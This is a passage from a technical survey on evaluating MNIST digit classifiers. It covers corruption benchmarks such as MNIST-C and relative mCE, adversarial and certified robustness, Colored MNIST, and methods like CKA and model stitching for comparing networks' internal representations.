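| Glass blur | 94.01 | 93.54 | 93.93 | 90.63 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 90.58 | 93.53 | 82.45 |
| Shear | 97.68 | 98.37 | 97.02 | 97.50 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 96.26 | 85.93 | 86.19 |
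| Rotation | 93.73 | 93.51 | 91.51 | 91.66 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 19.67 | 44.64 | 98.08 |
| Translation | 56.33 | 63.73 | 53.75 | 50.24 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 30.30 | 62.54 | 24.39 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 16.31 | 65.21 | 52.14 |
| Spatter | 97.76 | 98.13 | 96.00 | 95.20 |
| Dotted line | 98.09 | 95.74 | 93.15 | 98.46 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 83.83 | 70.09 | 96.19 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 78.47 | 79.76 | 62.81 |
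| **Published mean** | **91.21** | **77.60** | **80.06** | **82.46** |

The capsule network was the best of the six on clean digits and the worst on the benchmark. It made 61 errors on clean digits, compared with 78 for the ordinary network, but its mean on the benchmark was 13.6 percentage points worse. Someone choosing between the two by clean accuracy would have picked the capsule network, which misread four fifths of the brightened digits.

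Mu and Gilmer's published means include the clean images as a sixteenth test. Over the 15 corruptions alone, the ordinary network scores 90.68% and the capsule network 76.14%, both a little lower than published. Later papers leave the clean images out, so their averages look slightly worse than they should next to Mu and Gilmer's.

Almost the whole gap between these two networks comes from brightness, fog and stripe. On the other 12 corruptions they average 89.98% and 89.66%, and the capsule network is ahead on six, though its lead on shot noise is a single image. Brightness, fog and stripe change large areas of the background, which is uniformly empty in clean MNIST images. The capsule network seems to depend on an empty background, and is otherwise about as robust as the ordinary one.

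### Relative mean corruption error

A plain average gives most influence to the corruptions on which models differ by many points. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a measure that adjusts for difficulty by comparing each model with a baseline. On MNIST-C, where each corruption has one strength, the relative corruption error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ is

$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{E_c^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f}{E_c^b - E_{\text{clean}}^b}$$

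where $E$ is an error rate and $b$ is the baseline, here the ordinary network. The measure divides the accuracy that the model loses to the corruption by the accuracy that the baseline loses. The average over all corruptions, times 100, is the relative mean corruption error, or relative mCE. The baseline scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

On brightened digits, the capsule network's error rate rises from 0.61% to 80.33%, and the baseline's from 0.78% to 2.68%:

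$$\frac{80.33-0.61}{2.68-0.78}=\frac{79.72}{1.90}\approx 42$$

The network's relative mCE is 531. Brightness alone contributes 280 of that (42/15 × 100), which is over half. The average over the other 14 corruptions is 269.

Brightness dominates relative mCE because it barely lowers the baseline's accuracy, which makes the denominator small. The baseline loses 42.9 points to translation and only 1.9 to brightness, so a point lost to brightness counts 23 times as much as a point lost to translation. Nothing suggests that misreading a digit because of its brightness does 23 times as much harm. The capsule network ranks last by mean accuracy, but one of the adversarially trained networks ranks last by relative mCE, with a score of 579. A report of corruption robustness therefore needs to include the score on every corruption, whatever summary it uses.

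Relative mCE also favours models that are poor to begin with, because it subtracts their clean error. A program that guesses at random has an error rate of 90% on both clean and corrupted digits, so its relative mCE is zero, a perfect score. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) reports a milder case, a brain-inspired classifier that misclassifies 11.7% of clean digits. Its relative mCE was 34.1, while ResNet-18, with 0.9% errors on clean digits, had 99.9. Zhang presents this as a trade of accuracy for robustness, but anyone who saw only the relative mCE would pick the model with 13 times as many clean errors.

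(Zhang's figures are not comparable with Mu and Gilmer's. He calls his test set MNIST-C too, but made it by applying the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs, at five strengths each, and his baseline is a different network.)

### How much ordinary networks differ

Mu and Gilmer's score for the ordinary network has been hard to reproduce. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) trained what should have been the same network from five random starts. The five runs averaged 86.30% over the 15 corruptions, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. The original 90.68% is more than eight standard deviations higher. Random starts can't explain a gap that large, so some detail of the training must differ.

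Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested three other ordinary networks as controls in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. The networks scored 98.8%, 99.1% and 99.5% on clean digits, and averaged 74.3%, 86.9% and 89.8% on corrupted ones. The range between them therefore widened from 0.7 points to 15.5. On fog alone, the three scored 23%, 50% and 79%, while Mu and Gilmer's network scored 92%.

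Differences of this size make the test useful for near-perfect models, since a gap of hundreds of images on one corruption is clear without careful statistics. Smaller gaps need more care because the 150,000 images in MNIST-C are not independent. They show only 10,000 different digits, each in 15 versions, and a model that barely classifies a clean digit correctly will probably fail on several of its versions. A bootstrap for the average across corruptions should therefore resample whole digits with all their versions, or better, whole writers. For separate tests on the 15 corruptions, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/15, or about 0.0033.

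With a standard deviation of 0.52 points between runs, five runs per training recipe give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two recipes. Detecting a one-image difference on clean MNIST takes far more runs.

### Why training on the corruptions spoils the test

MNIST-C is meant to show how a model handles corruptions it has not seen in training. To show what happens when a model has seen them, Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network further on corrupted digits in three ways. The averages again include clean images.

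| Test images | No corrupted training images | The 30 other corruptions | All 31 | Only the tested corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.33% | 87.39% | 96.88% | 99.07% |
| Canny edges | 67.17% | 73.98% | 95.72% | 99.11% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 75.36% | 98.21% | 99.28% |
| Scale | 96.01% | 85.40% | 97.54% | 99.39% |
| Mean of MNIST-C | 91.21% | 92.58% | 97.60% | 99.15% |

A network trained on a corruption classifies digits with that corruption almost as accurately as clean ones. Training on the other 30 corruptions instead raises mean accuracy by little more than a point, and lowers it on stripe and scale. On its own, the 97.60% in the third column would overstate the network's robustness, because little of the improvement carries over to a corruption the network has not seen, as the second column shows.

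Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to say so if they do. They allow ordinary data augmentation, including cropping, but acknowledge that cropping overlaps with translation. This exception matters a great deal on MNIST, because many of the best models train on randomly shifted digits to lower their clean error rate, and translation is the corruption that hurts the ordinary network most. If training on shifted digits raised the ordinary network's translation score from 56% to 99%, its average over the 15 corruptions would rise by nearly 3 points even if its other 14 scores stayed the same.

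A fair comparison trains both models with the same augmentation. This is impossible if the models are already trained, so it is best to leave out every corruption that resembles either model's augmentation and to list the corruptions left out.

Rusak and colleagues found an augmentation that helps more widely. They trained a network on a mixture of clean digits and digits with random noise added to every pixel, which raised average accuracy on MNIST-C from 86.9% to 92.4%. Almost half of the gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91% even though fog looks nothing like noise. Accuracy on translated digits did not improve. They used the noise strength that scored best on MNIST-C itself, so some of the gain comes from selection on the test set, though hardly enough to account for all 5.5 points.

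### Adversarial robustness

An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn a 3 into an 8, so a test of adversarial robustness needs a limit. The usual one for MNIST restricts every pixel separately. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker may replace an image $x$ with any $x'$ in the set

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : |x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } j\}$$

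where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit, most often 0.3. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly for every $x'$ in the set. At a limit of 0.5 no model could do better than chance, because the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Nobody can try all the allowed images, so researchers estimate robust accuracy from two sides. One way is to attack the model. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

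1. Start from the image or from a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate how the model's loss, the measure of error used in training, changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit.
5. Repeat, perhaps 100 times, and check whether the model now misreads the image.

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

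The other way, which Le and Cao used, is to prove that no allowed change can alter the answer. Interval bound propagation does this by calculating with ranges in place of numbers. If each input $x_j$ of a unit lies within $r_j$ of a central value $c_j$, the unit's weighted sum must lie in the range

$$b+\sum_j w_j c_j \;\pm\; \sum_j |w_j|\, r_j$$

With inputs of 0.6 and 0.4, a limit of 0.3 and weights of 2 and −1, for example, the sum is normally 0.8 but can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 1.7. The calculation passes such ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for the right digit is still above the highest possible score for every other digit, the image is certified. The ranges are usually too wide, since the method assumes that all units can reach their extremes at once. Slower programs tighten them by splitting the problem into cases, but the time this takes can grow exponentially.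 Certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof, is thus a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) gives an example in which one network is tested on 300 MNIST images with a perturbation limit of 0.2. A widely used verifier certified the network on 245 images and a new verifier certified it on 250, while PGD attacks failed on 258. The network's true robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 83.3% and 86.0%. Changing the verifier alone raised its certified accuracy by 1.7 points, so two models should be compared with the same verifier and time limit.

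The bounds can also be very far apart. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a network that kept 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a limit of 0.3. The paper lists the network's certified accuracy as about zero, because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true share of certifiable images as high as 31%. The network may be about as robust as the attacks suggest, even though the verifier could not prove it in that time.

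### What robust MNIST networks learned

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and co-workers proposed what became the standard way to train robust networks. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x'),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the label and $L$ is the loss. PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation at every training step. An MNIST network trained this way kept about 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks tested, at a perturbation limit of 0.3.

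A year later Lukas Schott and co-workers, who also built ABS, examined how the network did this. According to Mu and Gilmer, it had learned to threshold its input at around 0.5. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so after a change of at most 0.3, the background is still below about 0.3 and the strokes are still above about 0.7. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes most of the attack before the network classifies the digit. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes can cross the threshold.

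This is robustness to the specified attack, but it depends on a peculiarity of MNIST and on this limit, and it fails when a change is larger than the limit. The adversarially trained networks scored between 50% and 57% on impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels fully black or white, and between 10% and 45% on brightness. Random guessing gives 10%. Thresholding would explain both results, since a background raised above 0.5 would count as ink, but Mu and Gilmer did not test this explanation directly.

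Another weakness of their comparison is that the adversarially trained networks differ from the ordinary one in architecture as well as training. Rusak and colleagues compared each of three attack-resistant networks with an ordinarily trained control of the same architecture. The attack-resistant network was less accurate on corrupted digits in all three pairs, averaging 75.6%, 68.6% and 87.0% on MNIST-C, compared with 86.9%, 74.3% and 89.8% for the controls. The gap was smallest for the network trained against changes limited in total size, which had no per-pixel limit to exploit.

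Training on noise, by contrast, raised accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.1 from 55.8% to 73.6%, so the noise-trained network did better on both tests. Its accuracy under PGD was still far below the 98.6% that a purpose-built network from Melis and colleagues reached under AutoAttack at the same limit.

### Whether the adversarial test is saturating too

Most recent work aims at certified accuracy. Certified training replaces the attack in Madry's formula with bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP), or combines the two, so that the finished network is easy to verify. Melis and colleagues added a second network, trained with PGD, as a teacher. The certifiable network learns to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones. At a limit of 0.3, it has a certified accuracy of 93.98% and an accuracy of 94.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known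 to within 66 test images. A network that need not be certifiable might do better against attacks, since it is less constrained.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports a slightly higher certified accuracy, 94.00%, for plain interval bound propagation, a method from the late 2010s. This result came just from tuning the method's settings with an automatic search.

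| Method at a limit of 0.3 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, settings from 2021 | 97.67% | 93.10% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| Plain IBP, retuned in 2025 | 98.54% | 93.80% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP, bounds combined with attacks | 98.74% | 93.90% | Melis and colleagues |
| TAPS or STAPS, part bounds and part attacks | 98.56% | 93.95% | Melis and colleagues |
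| IBP with a teacher | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| Plain IBP, automatic search | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |

Tuning the oldest method better gained 0.9 points, more than four times the spread of the other five rows. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that methods of this type have probably reached a performance barrier on MNIST, and advise caution about further claims of progress. Melis and colleagues, who improved on the previous best by three images, also call the existing results saturated.

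By Akhtar and colleagues' index, certified accuracy at 0.3 is also a worse test for ranking the leading models than clean accuracy is. The five best certified accuracies in the two papers are 94.00, 93.98, 93.95, 93.90 and 93.90%. The gap between first and fifth is ten images, with a standard error of 34, so $R$ is 0.30 and the index is 0.92 even when all 10,000 images count. With the same setting, the best ensembles on clean MNIST had an index of only 0.09.

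It is less clear that the scores are near a ceiling. A person could presumably still read most digits after a change of 0.3, because the white strokes stay much lighter than the black background. If so, the test is stagnated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense, and a method that does not rely on interval bounds could still improve the scores. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the barrier to interval-based training, not to the digits.

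Certified robustness also lowers accuracy on clean digits. The network with 94.00% certified accuracy misreads 148 clean images, several times as many as a good ordinary network. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods across the range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, since a single pair of numbers depends on which of the two the researcher favoured in tuning. On CIFAR-10, they found that settings tuned on the test set nearly always looked better than settings tuned on a validation set, and concluded that earlier published results are substantially inflated.

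### Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Martin Arjovsky and co-workers, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST to test whether a network relies on a misleading cue. Unlike corruptions and attacks, which change only the test images, Colored MNIST changes the training images too. Images are labelled as showing a digit from 0 to 4 or from 5 to 9, but a random quarter are given the wrong label. Each digit is then coloured red or green. The colour matches the assigned label for 80% of the images in one training group and 90% in another, but for only 10% of the test images.

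A network that identifies every shape correctly scores 75% in both training and testing, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. A network that uses only colour does better in training, scoring 85% if the groups are of equal size, but scores only 10% in testing.

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Following the colour | 85% | 10% |
| Reading the shape perfectly | 75% | 75% |
| Network with ordinary training | 87% | 17% |
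| Network with invariant risk minimisation | 71% | 67% |
| Ordinary training with the colour removed | 74% | 73% |

A network trained in the ordinary way relied mostly on colour. Invariant risk minimisation, which the dataset was built to demonstrate, penalises a network for using features whose relation to the label differs between the training groups. Colour is such a feature, while shape predicts the label equally well in both groups. The method recovered most of the accuracy of a network that can't see colour.

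The numbers are extreme by design, and relying on colour improves a network's accuracy on the training data. Tuning is also awkward, because choosing settings on validation images from the training groups favours networks that exploit colour, while choosing them by the test score reveals which cue is false. Researchers who compare methods on Colored MNIST need to state how they chose the settings, because that alone can decide the result.

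Colored MNIST is a test of training methods rather than finished models, because a network trained on grey digits has had no chance to learn the false link between colour and label. It is relevant when the training data may contain a similar shortcut, for example if most cheques from one bank are blue and happen to be for small amounts.

### Choosing a test, and the choice of changes

The tests measure different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Corruption tests are the natural choice for digits from scanners or cameras. Adversarial tests are for systems that someone has a reason to deceive, but a limit on how much each pixel can change may not match the real threat, since a forger with a pen can change a few pixels completely. If neither concern applies, a large lead in adversarial robustness is a poor reason to prefer a model, especially if the model makes a hundred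 more errors on clean digits.

A common objection to robustness scores is that they depend on which corruptions the test includes. The capsule network, for example, trails the ordinary network by 14.5 points over all 15 corruptions, but leads by two points, 88.0% to 85.9%, on the average of shear, scale, rotation and translation. It would therefore have ranked as more robust on a benchmark of geometric changes alone. Similar reversals occur in *uTHCD-C* (2026), a corruption benchmark for handwritten Tamil, where GoogLeNet beats EfficientNet by 18 points on Gaussian noise but loses by 15 on Gaussian blur. Another network scores 95.8% on thinned strokes and 11.1% on impulse noise, so its average is a poor guide to its accuracy on almost any single corruption.

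Mu and Gilmer set the strength of MNIST-C's corruptions by how much they hurt convolutional networks, so the benchmark may miss weaknesses in other kinds of model. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that a fixed list of corruptions stops researchers from picking the ones on which their own model does well. That is a good reason to report results on all 15 corruptions, but it doesn't make the unweighted average meaningful for any particular use.

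Their own definition of corruption robustness suggests a remedy, since it weights each corruption by how often it occurs in practice. If $p_c$ is the share of images with corruption $c$, counting clean images as one of the cases, the error rate to expect in use is

$$E_{\text{use}}=\sum_c p_c\,E_c$$

Suppose that all images are clean except for a share $p$ with raised brightness. The capsule network beats the ordinary network by 0.17 points on clean digits and trails it by 77.65 points on bright ones. The two are equally good when $0.17(1-p)=77.65\,p$, which gives $p=0.0022$, or one bright image in about 460. The ordinary network is therefore better for a scanner that overexposes one page in a hundred. If overexposure never happens but digits are often off centre, the capsule network is better, despite having the worst average of the six. Sorting a few hundred images from the actual scanner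 by fault gives a rough estimate of how often the common faults occur, but measuring a fault as rare as one in 460 takes several thousand images.

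## Comparing what models compute inside

The capsule network that Mu and Gilmer tested made fewer errors on clean digits than the ordinary network but misread four fifths of the brightened ones. Its score on clean digits did not show this weakness, because a test set records only a network's final answers to one kind of image. Comparing the inner layers of two models can show that they reach the same answers in different ways, but a test of behaviour is needed to determine whether one way is better.

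Networks trained on MNIST are likely to differ in ways that don't show up in their test results. Pixels near the edge of the image are white in almost every digit, and a white pixel has the value 0, so it adds nothing to a weighted sum whatever its weight. Two networks can have very different weights for those pixels and still agree on nearly every test image, though they could disagree on a digit with a speck of ink at the edge.

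Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the layer's activations but doesn't change the function the network computes. So it makes no sense to compare unit 5 in one network with unit 5 in another, and comparisons have to use the whole layer instead.

### Collecting the activations

A layer's representation of an image is the list of numbers, or activations, that its units produce for that image. For $n$ images and a layer of $p$ units, the lists form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. The other network gives a matrix $Y$ for the same images, perhaps with a different number of columns. The comparison takes five steps:

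1. Feed the same images to both networks in the same order, with dropout and other random parts of training switched off.
2. Save the activations of several layers, including an early one and the last one before the ten digit scores. If the networks differ in depth, compare every layer of one with every layer of the other.
3. Subtract each column's average, so that every unit has an average of zero.
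4. Calculate a similarity score for each pair of layers.
5. Calculate the same score for two controls: two runs of one recipe with different seeds, and two untrained networks.

MNIST's test set, with 10,000 images, is about large enough for comparing what models compute inside. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA, the score defined below, was stable with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, while a variant that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000. An ensemble has no single inner layer, so its members have to be compared one by one.

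The seed control shows how similar two networks are when the recipe is the same. If two runs of recipe A score 0.90 and a run of A scores 0.89 with a run of B, there is no sign that the recipes lead to different representations. Several runs of each recipe allow a permutation test. Five runs of each give 20 same-recipe pairs and 25 mixed pairs. The test subtracts the average score of the mixed pairs from that of the same-recipe pairs, then repeats this for all 126 ways of splitting the ten networks into two groups of five. If the true split gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

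The untrained control measures the similarity that comes from the architecture and the images alone, which can be surprisingly high. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, untrained networks had a CKA of 0.864 and trained networks had a CKA of 0.612, so training had made them less alike. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one instead measures how far training has changed the representation.

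### Linear centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment, or CKA, as a way to compare networks. For matrices whose columns have an average of zero, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The matrix $Y^\top X$ has one entry for each pair of units, one from each network. The entry is the sum over all images of the product of the two units' activations, so it is far from zero when the activations rise and fall together or in opposition. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

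CKA has the same value when computed by comparing images instead of units. $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between the first network's activations for every pair of images, and $YY^\top$ contains the same for the second network. CKA is high when the two sets of similarities agree. Both matrices' size depends only on the number of images, so CKA can compare layers of different widths.

A toy case needs only four images. Suppose one network has a single unit with activations $X=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and another has a single unit with $Y=(1,-1,1,-1)$. The products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to zero, so CKA is 0. Now suppose a third network has both units, and call its matrix $Z=(X,Y)$. Then

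$$Z^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top X=4,\quad Z^\top Z=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \text{CKA}(X,Z)=\frac{16}{4\times\sqrt{32}}=0.71$$

The third network's representation includes everything in the first's, but their CKA score is well below 1. CKA measures overall similarity and doesn't detect when one representation includes another.

The score also depends heavily on the size of the activations. If the second unit's activations in $Z$ are multiplied by $c$, the result becomes

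$$\text{CKA}(X,Z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^4}}$$

With $c=0.3$ the score is 0.996, even though the small unit separates images that the first network cannot distinguish. The score falls to 0.11 with $c=3$, although all of $X$ is still present. Because of the fourth power, a few units or directions with large variation can almost entirely determine the score.

CKA does not change when the units are reordered, the whole representation is rotated, or all units are scaled equally. It does not account for the labels or for what the later layers do with the activations.

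Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA by training ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another copy should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while predicting one layer from the other by linear regression found it 45.4% of the time. Versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that ignores any reversible linear change, found it at most 15.1% of the time. But on transformers, the design behind most language models, a version of canonical correlation analysis did better than linear CKA at three of the four places in the layers where activations were recorded.

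CKA can make wide layers look similar even when they are unrelated. If two layers of $p$ units contain only unrelated random numbers, their CKA over $n$ images is about $p/(n+p)$, not zero. With 10,000 digits, that is only 0.01 for 128 units, but 0.71 for a convolutional layer with 32 values at each of the 784 pixel positions, or 25,088 units. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of the formula for such cases. Averaging each of the 32 values over all positions also solves the problem, but discards information about where a stroke lies in the image.

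CKA may not distinguish near-perfect classifiers at their last hidden layer. If two networks both mapped all images of each digit to a single point, with the ten points equally far apart, their CKA would be exactly 1, however differently they computed those points. Real networks only approach this state, but Kornblith and colleagues found that the last layers of their CIFAR-10 networks had about ten directions in common, the same as the number of classes. Researchers can check for this effect by calculating CKA separately for the images of each digit and averaging the ten results. On CIFAR-10, this gave similar results to using all the images together. The two methods may differ more on MNIST, where networks separate the classes more completely.

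### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations for the training images while the network stays fixed. It shows what information can be recovered from the layer with a weighted sum of its activations. The probe is scored on the test images.

Kornblith and colleagues used probes to check a result from CKA. Deepening a network from 10 to 18 layers raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 94.8%, but with 66 layers it fell to 91.3%. CKA showed that more than half the layers of the deepest network were very similar to its last layer, as if they did nothing. Probe accuracy also stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The case is convincing because all three measurements, including the network's own accuracy, suggest that the extra layers in the deepest network did not help.

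On MNIST, a probe for the digit is not very informative, because it scores close to 100% on the later layers of any good network. A linear model gets around 90% even on raw pixels. It is more useful to probe for something the network was not trained to recognise, such as a digit's slant, or whether a student or a Census employee wrote it. Illarionov and Khudorozhkov did a test of this kind with a classifier that identified heart patients from a network's inner layers.

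A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. Testing this requires removing the information from the layer and seeing whether the network's answers change. Probes also need an untrained network as a control, since even random layers preserve much of the information in the pixels.

### Model stitching

Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Let $A_{\text{early}}$ be the first few layers of network A and $B_{\text{late}}$ the remaining layers of network B. The combined network is

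$$h(x)=B_{\text{late}}\bigl(S\,A_{\text{early}}(x)\bigr)$$

where $S$ is a linear layer that translates between the two. Only $S$ is trained, while both halves stay fixed. If $h$ makes about as many errors as B, then A's early layers supply what B's later layers need.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls stitching a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable. Unlike CKA, stitching tests function, but it can be too lenient because on an easy task like MNIST the connecting layer may do much of the classifying itself. It is therefore best to keep $S$ small and to repeat the test with untrained early layers. If those also give a low error rate, the stitched network's success is weak evidence about A.

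A cheaper alternative chooses $S$ to reproduce B's activations as closely as possible, without using the labels. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes how such a least-squares match also yields a similarity score, the share of the variation in $Y$ that $X$ can predict:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_S\lVert Y-XS\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

Unlike CKA, this score depends on which representation is used to predict the other. In the toy case, the pair of units predicts the single unit perfectly ($R^2=1$), but the single unit predicts the pair with an $R^2$ of only 0.5. Stitching also depends on direction, so it should be done both ways. If A's early layers work with B's later layers, but B's early layers fail with A's later layers, A's representation probably contains something that B's lacks.

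### How well similarity scores track behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA is sensitive to outliers and that one can often change its value a lot without substantially changing what a network does.

Simple arithmetic shows how both can happen. Suppose two units in different networks are uncorrelated on 9,900 of 10,000 digits, but the other 100 digits are unusually thick and push both units up by 20 standard deviations. CKA between the two units is then 0.64. To see how CKA can be manipulated, suppose someone adds a second, uncorrelated unit to the one-unit network in the toy case, with three times the standard deviation of the first and a weight of zero in the next layer. The network's answers all stay the same, but its CKA with the original drops from 1 to 0.11.

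In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether a similarity score responds to changes that affect a model's behaviour. They deleted principal components, the separate directions in which activations vary, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. As they did so, they measured how accurately a linear probe could tell positive from negative film reviews. The probe's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the score showed more difference than it normally does between two models trained from different random seeds.

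| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two representations after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. CKA failed to detect the loss of most of the useful information because, as in the toy case, the largest components dominate it. The measure in the top row is too sensitive to the random seed. By that measure, the seventh layers of two BERT networks with different seeds are further apart than the seventh layer is from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues found Procrustes the most consistent across their tests.

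Their hardest test is the one most like comparing near-perfect MNIST models. They trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and measured each one's accuracy on 19 kinds of corrupted images. For each corruption, they took the most accurate network as a reference and checked whether networks whose activations on clean images differed more from the reference's also differed more in accuracy. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes. The clean-image activations contained almost no sign of which networks would cope with corruption.

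The similarity scores tracked behaviour more closely when behaviour varied more. Among 100 language models whose accuracy on a difficult test ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, the correlations were between 0.46 and 0.57. Internal similarity can therefore reflect large differences in behaviour, but the differences between runs of one image-recognition recipe seem too small to show up in it.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran a broader comparison, with 24 measures, six tests and 14 architectures. No measure won everywhere. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. For images, the best overall was the little-used Jaccard similarity. It finds the $k$ most similar images to each image $i$ in both representations and calculates how far the two sets of neighbours overlap:

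$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}$$

If the networks share six of an image's ten nearest neighbours, that image contributes 6/14, or 0.43. One outlier hardly affects $J$, because it can change only a few sets of neighbours.

An overall ranking can mislead for any single architecture, as the results for ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs show:

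| Test | CKA | Jaccard | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with differences in accuracy between seeds | 0.36 | −0.11 | 0.21 |
| Correlation with differences in predicted probabilities | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Telling apart networks trained on true and random labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Telling apart networks that rely on a planted shortcut to different degrees | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
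| Telling apart networks trained with different augmentation | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with the distance between layers | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A score of 1 is perfect in every row. CKA equals or beats Jaccard similarity in five of the six rows, although it ranks lower overall for images. The differences between rows matter more to someone comparing two good models, because the measures are very good at detecting that networks were trained differently, such as with random labels or a planted shortcut, but are only weakly related to differences in accuracy between seeds. None of the datasets contains handwriting, so for MNIST it is sensible to report both measures and to distrust a conclusion that depends on which one is used.

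### What small MNIST networks learn

Similarity scores show how much two networks differ but not what the difference is. For some small networks, researchers can read it directly from the weights. In a bilinear layer, each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, with no other non-linear step. The score for digit $k$ can then be rewritten exactly as

$$s_k=\sum_i \lambda_{k,i}\,(v_{k,i}\cdot x)^2$$

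Here $v_{k,i}$ is a pattern that can be displayed as an image, and $\lambda_{k,i}$ is its weight as evidence for the digit, or against it if negative. For the digit 5, the patterns with the largest positive weights respond to the horizontal stroke at the top.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained such networks on MNIST with and without random noise in the input to every layer. Without noise, the patterns were grainy and had large values near the edge of the image, where there is rarely any ink. Training with noise removed most of this and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the patterns cleaner still but brought accuracy back to its starting level. The plain network had partly learned accidents of the training images, but it was as accurate as the network trained with both noise and weight decay, which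 had learned clear strokes.

A follow-up paper, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), showed that the values at the edge affect behaviour. Using only the weights, the researchers designed a faint mask covering only edge pixels that contain ink in fewer than 1% of images. When they added it to test digits, a network trained without noise misread more of them than it did with random masks, and more often as the digit the researchers had chosen. Training with noise was not a complete defence, because masks over the whole image still worked.

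They also checked that the method finds what a network computes by training one to decide whether an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The strongest pattern in the network's weights was that 1.

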